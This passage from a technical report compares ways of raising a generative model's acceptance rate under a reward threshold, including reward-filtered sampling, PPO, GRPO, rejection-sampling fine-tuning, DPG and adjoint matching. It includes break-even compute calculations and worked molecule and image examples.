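Yu and colleagues tested the method on five sets of mathematics and science questions with two small Qwen models. The method was generally more accurate than best-of-n at the same number of generated answers. On three of the sets, the other methods gradually caught up as the number of answers grew. The theory predicts no advantage on easy problems, where best-of-n finds a good answer before the prompt contains enough examples.

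Thresholds of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1 worked about equally well, but 0.90 let in too many poor answers and 0.99 rejected nearly everything. Always showing the model its three highest-scoring answers, with no threshold, worked less well. On a hard problem, all three may be wrong, and the model then repeats their errors.

The same feedback makes a faulty reward more dangerous, because one wrong answer with a high score can influence all the later draws. The samples are also no longer independent, and the model may just rephrase a solution it has already seen, so this method is a poor choice for collecting varied samples. The draws have to run in sequence, and the model has to read a longer prompt each time. Yu and colleagues measured final accuracy, not draws per accepted sample, so the saving for a threshold run is unknown.

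### Comparing the methods

| Method | Requirement | Saving | Effect on the accepted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store all scored samples | Same model, prompt and settings | No new generation for stored samples that reach a new threshold | None |
| Stop after certain failure | A failure that later steps cannot undo | The rest of each failed sample | None |
| Stop on a partial score | A partial score that predicts the final one | 44% in the worked example, but double the cost per correct solution in Bi and colleagues' competition test | Favours good starts |
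| CARS | Token probabilities and a constraint that works on prefixes | 183 draws instead of 793 for 100 molecules | None |
| Quasi-rejection sampling | Output probabilities under both models | 3.75 draws instead of 5 in the exact worked example | None if β is large enough, otherwise an error the user can estimate |
| Noise guidance | Control of a diffusion sampler | A score of 7.35 instead of 6.32 in 18 minutes | Changes it, with no exact correction |
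| Sequential reward filtering | A reliable reward and room in the prompt | Higher accuracy for the same number of answers, mainly on hard problems | Changes it and makes samples dependent |

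## How fine-tuning raises the acceptance rate

When none of these methods saves enough, the remaining option is to fine-tune the model so that its acceptance rate rises from p to p'. Fine-tuning methods differ mainly in how much each sample influences the weight updates. This affects how fast the acceptance rate rises and which passing outputs the new model produces more often.

### Policy gradients

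Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training produces output y. At the start it equals the base model's a(y). As before, b(y) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so p' is the sum of π(y)b(y) over all outputs. Its gradient with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla p'=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,b(y)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)\,\big].$$

Moving the weights slightly in the direction ∇ln π(y) makes y more likely. A policy-gradient method estimates the average of b(y)∇ln π(y) from a batch of samples and takes a small step along it. In practice, the trainer replaces b(y) with the *advantage*, which is the reward minus an estimate of the average reward. This makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected direction. Samples that score above average become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

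Maximising p' alone changes the proportions of the passing outputs. In the four-output model with a threshold of 2, C starts with probability 0.15 and D with 0.05. If each output has its own adjustable score, the first step raises C's score three times as much as D's, because C is three times as common, and the gap then keeps widening. By the time 99% of outputs pass, about 99% of the passes are C, compared with 75% under rejection sampling, and D, which has the highest reward, has almost disappeared. A KL penalty counteracts this concentration on C.

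PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a widely used version. Its main addition is a limit on how far one batch of samples can move the model. Let ρ be the ratio of a token's probability under the current model to its probability when the trainer drew the sample. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where A is the advantage and clip keeps ρ within the given range. With ε = 0.2, making a good token more than 20% likelier than before earns no further credit, so the trainer can take several steps on one batch without moving too far.

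PPO estimates advantages using a *critic*, a second network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished output. In *Graph Generative Pre-trained Transformer*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used PPO on a model that generates molecules as sequences of atoms and bonds. Their critic was a copy of the generator with a different final layer. The reward was given only at the last token, and the critic's predictions helped assign credit to the earlier tokens.

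GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) removes the critic. The trainer draws a group of G outputs for the same prompt. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the rest of the objective has PPO's clipped form (*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, 2026).

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a success's advantage under a pass-or-fail reward as the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. If one of eight outputs succeeds, its advantage is 2.65, and each failure's is −0.38. If seven succeed, each success has an advantage of only 0.38. A lucky guess on a hard prompt therefore changes the weights much more than a routine success on an easy one. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses a version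 of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which reduces the lone success's advantage to 0.875.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

This fine-tuning method trains the model on its own accepted samples, using the same loss as in the original training. The trainer can run further rounds by drawing the next set of samples from the new model.

Rejected samples don't directly affect the weights. At the start of the first round, the expected update is the average of ∇ln π(y) over accepted samples. This equals ∇p'/p', the gradient of ln p', where p' is the acceptance rate of the model being trained. The update points in the same direction as the policy gradient on pass-or-fail rewards. When p' is 0.001, it is 1,000 times as long, but each training example takes an average of 1,000 draws to find.

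The two methods diverge as training continues. In the first round, rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains the model toward the accepted distribution g. A model that learned g perfectly would pass every time, but in practice the model learns it only approximately, and the trainer draws the second round's samples from this model. Suppose that after one round it returns C and D with probability 0.3 each and still fails 40% of the time. The next set of accepted samples will be half C and half D, although g is 75% C, so further rounds will reinforce the error.

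### Distributional policy gradient

Distributional policy gradient (DPG) corrects for this drift. The trainer draws from the current model but weights each sample by how common it should be under g:

$$\text{update}\ \propto\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{a(y)\,b(y)}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)\right].$$

In the example, C gets a weight of 0.15/0.3 = 0.5 and D gets 0.05/0.3 ≈ 0.17. Since the model produces them equally often, C counts three times as much as D in total, which restores the proportions of g. Failures get zero weight. The missing factor of 1/p affects only the step size.

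DPG minimises the KL divergence of g from the current model. If g' is the distribution of the current model's passing samples, the divergence splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,\pi)=\ln\frac{1}{p'}+\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,g').$$

The first term shrinks as the acceptance rate rises, and the second shrinks as the distribution of the new model's accepted samples approaches that of the base model's. The policy-gradient model that passes 99% of the time has a first term of 0.01 nats, but its second term is about 0.6 nats because it has almost stopped producing D. DPG reduces the sum of the two terms, so it suits a user who wants to sample faster from the base model's accepted distribution.

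The correction requires the probability of each output under both the base model and the current one. It can also be noisy, because an output that is common under the base model but rare under the current one gets a very large weight, so a single sample can dominate a batch.

### Training needs successes too

All of these methods learn from passing samples, and a model with a low acceptance rate seldom produces any. In GRPO, if every output in a group has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), a project that trains models to write code for AMD's graphics processors, proves that with a pass-or-fail reward this happens with probability

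$$p'^{\,G}+(1-p')^{G}.$$

At a success rate of 6%, 61% of groups of eight contain no success and so have no effect. At a success rate of 0.1%, the share rises to about 99.2%.

| Acceptance rate | Groups of 8 with no success | Draws per group that has a success | Draws per accepted sample in plain rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% | 14 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 104 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 1,004 | 1,000 |
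| 0.0001 | 99.92% | 10,004 | 10,000 |

The last two columns are nearly the same when successes are rare, so finding one useful group takes about as many draws as getting one accepted sample from the base model. Training may require thousands of useful groups. Larger groups don't help much, because a group of 1,000 is more likely to contain a success but also takes 1,000 draws. The formula is symmetric, so useful groups also become rare in GRPO as p' approaches 1. At p' = 0.99, 92.3% of groups contain no failure.

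*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between performance and the share of problems on which every attempt failed. This doesn't show that the missing training signal from those problems caused the worse performance, because a worse model fails every attempt on more problems whatever the training method.

Some researchers have tried to train on the failures as well. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes a fixed advantage of +1 for every success and −1 for every failure, so that a group of eight failures still changes the weights. It proves that the expected update from such groups raises pass@k for k = G, the group size. But the individual updates are very noisy when successes are rare. Making a few failures less likely spreads the lost probability over all the other outputs, and at p' = 0.001 nearly all of those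 fail too.

*HPO* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Because failures greatly outnumber successes in each batch, it reduces the weight of the negative updates and leaves the positive ones at full strength. This gives the rare successes more influence, but the model still learns nothing about how to pass from a group with no successes.

### Graded rewards, warm starts and staged thresholds

A graded reward gives partial credit, so outputs can score differently even when none passes. *AMDKernelVault* gives credit to code that compiles, whether or not it works, and reports that this raised the usable training signal from near zero to about 44%. But a model trained this way can become very good at writing code that compiles without ever passing the threshold, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one program in a group of eight compiles and the other seven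 don't, the compiling program gets an advantage of 2.65. A fully correct program in its place would get the same advantage, even if compiling earns only a fifth of the full reward. The trainer should therefore track the acceptance rate as well as the average reward.

A warm start raises p' before reinforcement learning begins, typically by ordinary training on examples that already pass. These can come from people, a stronger model or a rejection-sampling run. Raising p' from 0.001 to 0.05 increases the share of groups of eight that are useful from 0.8% to 34%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that making a previously impossible prompt solvable at all is enough to give some groups a signal. However, if the examples come from a source other than the base model, the model may learn that source's way of passing instead of the base model's.

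With staged thresholds, the trainer starts with an easy threshold and raises it after each round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Suppose one base-model sample in ten reaches the first threshold, one in ten of those reaches the second, and one in ten of those reaches the third. Collecting 1,000 samples above the third threshold from the base model takes about a million draws. If each fine-tuned model learned its accepted distribution perfectly, three stages of 1,000 accepted samples would take 10,000 draws each, or 30,000 in total. If only half of each fine-tuned model's outputs reached the threshold used to train it, the total would be about 50,000. These totals don't include the compute used for training.

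In principle, the stages don't change the final distribution, because filtering at 0.4 and then at 0.8 is the same as filtering at 0.8. The risk is that the model learns imperfectly. In the example, only about ten of the 1,000 samples in the first stage reach the final threshold. If these include several unusual kinds of output, the model may fail to learn some of them, and the later stages will rarely recover them.

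Chen and colleagues raised the threshold in stages to generate molecules that should bind to GSK3β, a protein involved in cell signalling. A program predicted each molecule's activity against the protein on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the base model's molecules scored close to 0, so the researchers set thresholds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in turn. At each threshold, they collected 200,000 accepted molecules, trained for 6,000 steps and used the resulting model to generate candidates for the next. After the second round, the scores spanned the whole range, and they soon concentrated near the top.

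The researchers tightened the threshold in stages only when the base model rarely produced samples that met the final one. For a score of how drug-like a molecule is, the base model produced enough good candidates even at a threshold of 0.9, so every round could start from it. For ease of synthesis, where lower scores are better, the base model could produce molecules that met a threshold of 2.0 but rarely 1.5, so they trained a model at 2.0 and used it to collect samples for 1.5.

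PPO failed to produce high-scoring molecules on the GSK3β task. To keep training stable, Chen and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from the base model, and they blame this penalty for the failure. The reward was graded, so a lack of passing samples can't be the whole explanation. The comparison also favoured rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trained on 800,000 accepted molecules and had to generate many more to find them. PPO ran for 6,000 iterations with a batch size of 60, or about 360,000 molecules if every batch was new.

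### How the selection of training data affects the result

The choice of acceptance rule also affects training. Anil and colleagues call fine-tuning on selected samples GRAFT (generalised rejection sampling fine-tuning). Their theorem, described earlier, shows that the selection maximises a reshaped reward with a KL penalty. For a threshold, the reshaped reward is zero for every pass and minus infinity for every failure. If the trainer keeps only one copy of each duplicated structure, the reshaped reward is lower for structures the model produces often, which encourages variety.

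The theorem is especially useful for diffusion models. Many different noise paths can lead to the same image, so an image's exact probability is impractical to compute, and so is the KL divergence between two models' image distributions. Policy-gradient methods therefore usually ignore the divergence or penalise changes to the whole noise path, which is stricter than necessary. Selecting samples limits the divergence of the finished images without the need to calculate it.

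Rejection sampling guarantees that every selected sample meets the threshold, but a model fine-tuned on those samples can still produce ones that don't. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a molecule generator on its own stable molecules. If the generator had learned the distribution of accepted molecules perfectly, it would have produced only stable ones. After 90 rounds, with 32,768 molecules sampled in each, the share of stable molecules had risen from 90.50% to 90.76%, a difference within the margin of error.

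A modified version, P-GRAFT, did better with a ninth of the sampling. It trains the model only on the earlier, noisier part of generation and lets the base model finish each molecule. The trainer stores a partly denoised state from every run and keeps it if the finished molecule is stable. When the base model handled the last quarter of the steps, 92.61% of molecules were stable. Anil and colleagues explain the gain as a trade-off in which a noisier state gives less information about whether the molecule will be stable, but the early steps are easier for the network to learn.

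The training data had to include only one copy of each structure. Training on every stable molecule, duplicates included, left the model producing only a small subset of the molecules it could make before. With duplicates removed, about 95% of the generated molecules were unique, as before training. Even the best result saves little sampling, reducing the average number of draws per stable molecule only from 1.105 to 1.080. The base model already passes 90% of the time and has little room to improve, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where successes are rare.

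In a second test, Anil and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 to follow prompts more closely. Training on the best 25 of every 100 images raised an alignment score from 66.3 to 70.0 out of 100, and training on only the single best raised it to 71.2. Most of the improvement came from selecting the best quarter. Training on the best one of every four images, which selects the same fraction but leaves far fewer images to train on, raised the score to 69.4.

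Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result for thresholds in *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training*. Their base model, BAGEL, writes a text plan before generating an image. They generated about 100 images for each of roughly 3,500 difficult prompts, 357,300 in total, and had a second model score how well each image matched its prompt. In one run, they trained only on the 57.1% of images that scored at least 0.5. In others, they trained on every image but weighted each by e^(5z), where z is the number of standard deviations its score is above the average. They could apply these weights to the loss for the plan, the loss for the image or both.

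| Training data | Objects, colours and positions correct (GenEval) | Text rendering |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 0.78 | 0.020 |
| All samples, equal weights | 0.79 | 0.010 |
| Samples above the threshold, equal weights | 0.78 | 0.009 |
| All samples, weighted plan loss | 0.79 | 0.057 |
| All samples, weighted image loss | 0.80 | 0.077 |
| All samples, both losses weighted | 0.83 | 0.189 |

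Training only on samples above the reward threshold did no better than training on all samples, and it did worse than full reward weighting on every measure the researchers reported. They conclude that how training uses the reward matters more than filtering on it.

The threshold in this comparison was lenient, and a higher one might have closed part of the gap, so the result doesn't show that thresholds are a poor choice in general. In a separate check, more than half of the images that an object detector marked as wrong still scored at least 0.5. The reward weights, e^(5z), were also very steep, so an image one standard deviation below another got less than a hundredth of its weight. This weighting has the same expected effect as soft acceptance with a strict setting, except that it discards no samples.

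The researchers didn't divide the weighted image loss by the average weight, 73.9, so the runs that used it trained on images at a larger effective scale, although a cap on the size of each update limited the effect. When they weighted only the plan loss, which they did normalise, the GenEval score was the same as with equal weights, though text rendering improved. Some of the advantage on GenEval may therefore come from the larger scale rather than the weighting.

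### Reward gradients and optimal control

All the methods so far use only the value of the reward. If the reward comes from a neural network, the trainer can also use its gradient to find a direction for improvement, even from an image that falls far short of the threshold. Training then no longer depends on successes appearing by chance. The simplest approach, which Uehara and colleagues call direct reward backpropagation, calculates how each weight affects the final reward through every denoising step. This can take a lot of memory.

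Optimal control offers another way to use the gradient. It treats a diffusion model as a randomly moving point that starts as noise and ends as an image. The trainer adds a steering term, u, to its motion:

$$dX_t=\big[v(X_t,t)+\sigma(t)\,u(X_t,t)\big]\,dt+\sigma(t)\,dW_t.$$

Here v is the base model's drift, σ sets the amount of noise, and W is random (Brownian) motion. With u = 0, the point moves exactly as it would under the base model, which is why researchers call the base model the *uncontrolled process*. Training looks for the u that minimises

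$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\int_0^1\tfrac12\,\|u(X_t,t)\|^2\,dt-\frac{r(X_1)}{\alpha}\right].$$

The first term penalises steering and equals the KL divergence of the steered paths from the base model's paths. This is therefore KL-regularised training in another form, with the tilted distribution as its target.

*Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control* (Tang, 2024) compares fine-tuning with rejection sampling. Soft acceptance and the best control reach the same distribution. Soft acceptance does so by discarding samples, which takes an infinite number of draws on average if the reward has no upper limit, while the best control needs only a single pass.

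The shifted normal distribution from the budgeting section, which exact rejection couldn't reach, is a simple case. Suppose a point starts at 0 and moves purely at random for one unit of time, so its final position follows a standard normal distribution. If the reward is the final position and α = 0.5, the target is the same distribution shifted up by 2. With a constant push of u = 2, every sample comes from the target distribution, at a steering cost of 2 nats.

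*Adjoint matching* is a method for learning the control. Shin, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, describe each iteration in four steps:

1. Generate an image with the current control, and store the whole path from noise to image.
2. Calculate the gradient of the reward at the finished image.
3. Work backwards along the path to find how a small change at each moment would have affected the final reward if the base model's drift had carried it forward. The result is the *adjoint*, written a(t), with its sign reversed because the method minimises a cost.
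4. Train the network so that u matches −σ(t)a(t) at each point on the path.

In the simple example, the base drift is zero, so the adjoint stays at −2 along the whole path and step 4 gives u = 2 immediately. In a real model, the drift is a large neural network, and step 3 requires a calculation through it at every point on the path.

The original researchers found the method partly by intuition and then checked that it had the right solution. Domingo-Enrich and Han (2026) later derived it from standard control theory in *Adjoint Matching through the Lens of the Stochastic Maximum Principle*. For the finished images to follow the tilted distribution, the base process must be *memoryless*, meaning that the starting noise and the finished image are independent. Otherwise the control can't fully correct for the starting point. Tang avoids this requirement by also learning a new distribution for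 the starting noise.

Shin and colleagues sped up adjoint matching by replacing the base model's drift in the control problem with a linear one and adjusting the terminal cost to keep the optimum the same. The adjoint then has an exact formula, so computing it requires no backward pass or stored paths. Training converged up to four times as fast. When they optimised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for PickScore, a model of human preferences, the average score rose from 21.82 to 23.16, compared with 23.00 for ordinary adjoint matching. But CLIPScore, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell from 0.275 to 0.252.

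Methods that use the reward's gradient can't train directly on a pass-or-fail reward, because it is flat on both sides of the cut-off and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. They have to use the underlying score or a smooth approximation to the threshold, and neither guarantees that every output will pass. They also can't use a reward that comes from unit tests or from a program that counts a plasmid's resistance genes.

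### What each method requires

Unlike plain rejection, every method in this section needs access to the model's weights and enough hardware to train it.

| Method | Additional requirements |
|---|---|
| PPO | A critic, token probabilities, and a stored base model for the KL penalty |
| GRPO | Token probabilities and groups with differing rewards, plus a stored base model if there is a KL penalty |
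| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Stored accepted samples, and a new model for each threshold if staged |
| Reward-weighted training | Stored samples with their rewards, and a choice of how steep the weights should be |
| DPG | A stored base model that can give the probability of any output |
| Direct reward backpropagation | A reward with a gradient, and memory for the calculation through the sampling steps |
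| Adjoint matching | A reward with a gradient, a stored base model and, in the original version, stored paths |

Fine-tuning methods also differ in how much hyperparameter tuning they need. Anil and colleagues compared GRAFT with DDPO, a policy-gradient method for diffusion models whose developers had used at most 400 prompts. With 1,600 prompts and the developers' settings, DDPO left the alignment score slightly below the base model's. With a looser limit on each update, the reward rose briefly, then collapsed after about 150 steps. A KL penalty prevented the collapse, but the gains remained small. GRAFT's training stage used mostly default settings for ordinary fine-tuning and improved the score at every level of selection tested.

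## Calculating when fine-tuning pays for itself

Fine-tuning takes compute before it yields anything, and then saves some on every accepted sample. It pays for itself only if the user wants enough samples. Let c be the cost of drawing and scoring one sample, and C_train the whole cost of training in the same units. Collecting M accepted samples costs cM/p with the base model and C_train + cM/p' with the fine-tuned one. The totals are equal at the break-even count,

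$$M^*=\frac{C_{\text{train}}}{c\left(\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{p'}\right)}.$$

Suppose training uses as much compute as 100,000 draws and raises the acceptance rate from 0.01 to 0.5. Each accepted sample then takes 2 draws on average instead of 100, so fine-tuning uses less total compute after about 1,020 accepted samples.

Nobody knows p' before training, but the formula can be rearranged so that this hardly matters:

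$$M^*=\frac{p\,C_{\text{train}}}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{1-p/p'}.$$

Here p·C_train/c is the number of accepted samples that the training budget would buy from the base model, which is 1,000 in the example. The fraction after it equals 2 if training doubles the acceptance rate and about 1.1 if training raises it tenfold. For a rare constraint, fine-tuning therefore pays for itself roughly when the user wants more accepted samples than the training budget would buy from the base model.

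When the base model's pass rate p is already high, fine-tuning can save few draws. It saves at most 1/p − 1 draws per accepted sample, which is one draw at p = 0.5 and 0.11 at p = 0.9. Anil and colleagues' best molecule generator raised the share of stable molecules from 90.5% to 92.6% after about 330,000 training samples. Counting samples alone, it would break even after 13 million stable molecules.

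If a run is already under way, M counts only the samples still to be collected. A user who can't predict the final number can filter the base model until they have M* accepted samples, and then train. The total cost is then at most twice what it would have been if they had known the number in advance. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, where the equivalent strategy is to rent skis until the rent adds up to the price of a pair, and then buy them.

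### What the training cost should include

Drawing a sample and training on it takes about four times as much computation as drawing it alone. For a transformer with N parameters, generating D tokens takes about 2ND operations. The trainer then runs the finished text through the model again, which takes another 2ND, and works backwards to find the gradient, which takes 4ND. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts 8ND for each rollout, meaning each sample that the trainer draws from the current model and learns from.

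Other counts include different steps. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) also uses 8ND for GRPO, but its figure covers one forward pass through the model, one through a stored reference model for the KL penalty, and the backward pass. It uses 14ND for PPO, which also trains a critic. Neither figure counts generating the text separately from reprocessing it. Adding 2ND to each to count both steps gives 10ND and 16ND, or five and eight draws.

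The compute ratio between a training rollout and a draw depends on how long scoring takes. If generating a sample takes G and scoring it takes S, a draw takes G + S and a training rollout takes about 4G + S, because the trainer scores each sample only once. If scoring takes almost no compute, a rollout takes about as much compute as four draws. If generation takes one second and scoring by simulation takes ten minutes, a rollout takes barely more than one draw, and comparing the two methods by sample count is accurate enough.

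Counting arithmetic operations also only approximates hardware time. A GPU can process all the tokens of a finished text at once but has to generate them one by one, so a rollout may take less than four times as long as a draw. Measured GPU-hours, if available, are a better basis for the calculation.

In their shortest training run, Limozin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 46,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems, going through the set three times, then ran 50 steps of reinforcement learning with 1,024 rollouts each. This took 3.63 × 10¹⁹ operations, two-thirds of them for training on the worked solutions. One 4,200-token answer from the same model takes about 5.9 × 10¹³ operations, so the training used as much compute as 617,000 draws. This leaves out the compute that another model, DeepSeek-R1, used to write the solutions, which a user without a ready-made set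 would have to add. Setlur and colleagues include this kind of compute in their totals, adding 2ND for every draw that went into finding a correct solution before training began.

Training for longer raises p' further, but by less and less. Limozin and colleagues also trained for 500 steps at a lower learning rate, which raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.6 to 57.0. If these averages were acceptance rates, the longer run would save 0.044 draws per accepted answer but use up to 1.8 million more draws, so the savings would offset the extra draws only after about 40 million accepted answers.

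The formula assumes that a draw costs the same before and after training. If it costs c' afterwards, the saving per accepted sample is c/p − c'/p'. Suppose training raises the acceptance rate from 0.2 to 0.5 but doubles the length of the answers, and with it the cost of a draw. The saving falls from the cost of 3 original draws to the cost of 1, so the break-even count triples. This can happen with reasoning models. Limozin and colleagues' model averaged 4,200 tokens per answer during the short run, while a rival method averaged 2,200 with the same base model.

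If a training run succeeds with probability s, a user who keeps trying needs 1/s runs on average, which multiplies the break-even count by 1/s. Some failures are hard to notice. Limozin and colleagues found that, since September 2024, DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, had been discarding part of the gradient in one memory-saving configuration, so only the first portion of each batch affected the weights. Together with a smaller bug in another library, this lowered their model's average score from 54.0 to 48.3. Nothing crashed, so a user could easily have concluded that fine-tuning wasn't worth its cost.

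Stored samples from the base model remain useful when the reward threshold changes, but a fine-tuned model may need retraining. The break-even count then applies to each training run separately. If a project needs 1,000 samples at each of five thresholds, and each threshold requires its own model with a break-even count of 1,020, none of the training runs breaks even, although the project collects 5,000 samples in all. A model trained on a graded reward may work for several nearby thresholds, which the user can check with a short pilot at each.

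### A worked case: low-force molecules

In *Guiding Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning for Stable Molecule Generation*, Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a diffusion model that places atoms in three-dimensional space and had been trained on about 100,000 small organic molecules. Their PPO-style method, RLPF, rewards small forces on the atoms. In a relaxed molecule, the forces on each atom nearly cancel. Large remaining forces mean that the structure is strained and would change shape. The researchers counted how many draws the model needed, before and after fine-tuning, to produce 10,000 molecules with a root-mean-square force below 0.2 electronvolts per ångström.

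| | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Draws for 10,000 accepted molecules | 36,400 | 19,400 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.275 | 0.515 |
| Draws per accepted molecule | 3.64 | 1.94 |
| Time | 1,418 seconds | 792 seconds |

Training saved 1.70 draws per accepted molecule but used 51,200 draws itself (100 rounds of 512 molecules). Counting only samples, it breaks even at about 30,000 accepted molecules. For the 10,000 molecules in the test, training and sampling together took 70,600 draws, almost twice as many as filtering the base model.

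Gradient steps raise the break-even count further. Each molecule takes 1,000 denoising steps, and the method computes a gradient at each step. If a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, as it does for transformers, a training molecule takes as much compute as about four draws. The break-even count is then 120,000 molecules, which is more than the original training set contains.

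A third estimate uses hardware time. The fine-tuned model saved 627 seconds per 10,000 accepted molecules, so each hour of training on equally fast hardware adds about 57,000 accepted molecules to the break-even count. Zhou and colleagues trained on 13 H100 GPUs. If the sampling test ran on one H100, each hour of training would add about 750,000.

#### Which reward the tested model learned from

Zhou and colleagues trained several versions of the model but don't say which one they used in this test. They trained one version on forces calculated with density functional theory (DFT), an accurate but slow quantum-chemical method, and another on GFN2-xTB, a much faster approximation. The test used GFN2-xTB to decide which molecules to accept.

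If the tested model was trained on GFN2-xTB forces, the test measured the same quantity that training had optimised, and scoring a molecule took about the same amount of computation in both. If it was trained on DFT forces, the improvement carried over from one method of calculation to another, which would be better evidence that the molecules are physically sound. Training would also have taken more computation, since calculating DFT rewards used 500 processor cores, compared with 15 for GFN2-xTB. The count of 51,200 samples is the same either way, so the estimate of 30,000 doesn't depend on which forces the model was trained on, but an estimate of the total computation does.

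The DFT-trained model also produced fewer new molecules. The training set lacked 58.6% of its valid and distinct outputs, compared with 65.7% for the base model. The researchers argue that this may be harmless because the full dataset of about 130,000 molecules, which includes the training set, already contains nearly every stable molecule of its kind. For a user who wants only new molecules, the acceptance test should include novelty. If novelty fell by the same proportion in the tested model, and equally among low-force molecules, training would then raise the acceptance rate by a factor of 1.67 instead of 1.88.

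Zhou and colleagues also tried three settings for PPO's limit on how far each update can move the model. With the limit effectively removed, the reward rose quickly and later collapsed. A user who needed all three runs to find a good setting would have used about 154,000 training samples, and the break-even count would be about 90,000, not including gradient steps.

#### The control that trained on filtered samples

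Part of the gain from reinforcement learning might come just from training for longer. To test this, Zhou and colleagues drew 51,200 molecules from the base model, kept those that passed a chemical validity check, and continued ordinary training on them. They then measured how many of each model's molecules were stable, here meaning that every atom has the right number of bonds.

| Model | Stable | Valid | Not in the training set |
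|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 82.0% | 91.9% | 65.7% |
| Trained on filtered samples | 89.5% | 93.2% | 81.5% |
| RLPF with DFT forces | 93.4% | 98.2% | 58.6% |

The control closed about two-thirds of the gap in stability, and its molecules were more novel. But it was a weak test of training on filtered samples, because the filter removed only about one molecule in twelve. If every stable molecule is also valid, filtering the base model's outputs for validity leaves a set that is 82.0/91.9 = 89.2% stable. A model that learned the filtered distribution perfectly would match that figure, so the control had already reached the highest stability that training on this filtered set could produce.

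A fairer control would have kept only molecules with small forces, the property that RLPF rewarded. At the base model's acceptance rate of 0.275, the same 51,200 draws would have yielded about 14,000 such molecules. The researchers also measured the control on bonds, not forces, so its results don't give an acceptance rate for the 0.2 threshold or a break-even count.

### Why filter after fine-tuning

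The fine-tuned molecule model still failed on almost half its draws, and its outputs had to pass the same test as the base model's. Kim and colleagues recommend this combination of fine-tuning and filtering as a general method, which they call GUARD. They fine-tune a model to approximate the accepted distribution, then draw from it until an output passes. Filtering guarantees that every output they keep passes the test, which fine-tuning alone can't do.

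Kim and colleagues also prove that, in some cases, no amount of training could make the filter unnecessary without changing the distribution. Their theorem concerns efficient autoregressive models, which include all standard language models. These write one token at a time, and their computation per token grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the text so far. The theorem assumes that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but no quick method for deciding whether a solution exists. Most computer scientists believe this, though nobody had proved it when Kim and colleagues wrote. If it is true, there is an efficient model and an efficient pass-or-fail check that together produce an accepted distribution, g, that no efficient autoregressive model can match.

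The proof uses 3SAT, the logic puzzle of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions.

1. Take a base model that writes a puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and gives every well-formed combination some probability.
2. Let the check accept an output only if the solution is correct. This is quick to verify.
3. The accepted distribution then contains only puzzles that have a solution, each followed by a correct one.
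4. Suppose an efficient autoregressive model matched this distribution. It would give a puzzle a positive probability as an opening exactly when the puzzle has a solution.
5. Multiplying the model's token probabilities gives the probability of any opening quickly. Anyone could therefore find out quickly whether a puzzle has a solution, which contradicts the assumption.

This is difficult because the model has to write the puzzle before the solution and can't revise it later, while the filter checks both. Greedy constrained decoding distorts the distribution of ordinary text for a similar reason.

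The theorem applies only to exact matches in the worst case. It doesn't rule out a close approximation, and some constraints are easy to match exactly. For example, if every text must start with a given phrase, the model can continue from that phrase.

### What is lost when the proposal changes

Filtering a fine-tuned model guarantees that every sample passes but not that the samples follow g. Kim and colleagues' second theorem is the formula that split DPG's objective into two parts. For a fine-tuned model a' whose accepted samples follow g', it reads

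$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,a')=\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,g')-\ln p'.$$

The first term on the right is the error that remains after filtering. The second, −ln p', is the logarithm of the average number of draws per accepted sample.

On passing outputs, a'(y) = p'g'(y), so ln(g/a') equals ln(g/g') − ln p', and averaging over g gives the theorem. In the four-output example, g returns C 75% of the time and D 25%. If a fine-tuned model returns each with probability 0.3, 60% of its draws pass, so −ln p' is 0.51 nats. The accepted samples are half C and half D, which adds an error of 0.13 nats, for a total of 0.64.

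Both terms on the right are at least zero, so neither can exceed the total. If training reduces the total to 1.5 nats, at least e^(−1.5), or 22%, of the model's draws must pass the filter, and the error after filtering can't exceed 1.5 nats. A high acceptance rate alone doesn't limit this error, because a model that writes one passing text repeatedly has every draw accepted and can still be very far from g.

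#### Break-even counts for the two text tasks

Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on the tasks from the start of the report, which were writing 30-token passages containing "amazing" and writing happy endings for stories with gloomy openings. Their best version began with a short prompted phase and continued with DPG.

| | "Amazing" passages | Happy endings |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate before training | 0.0023 | 0.005 |
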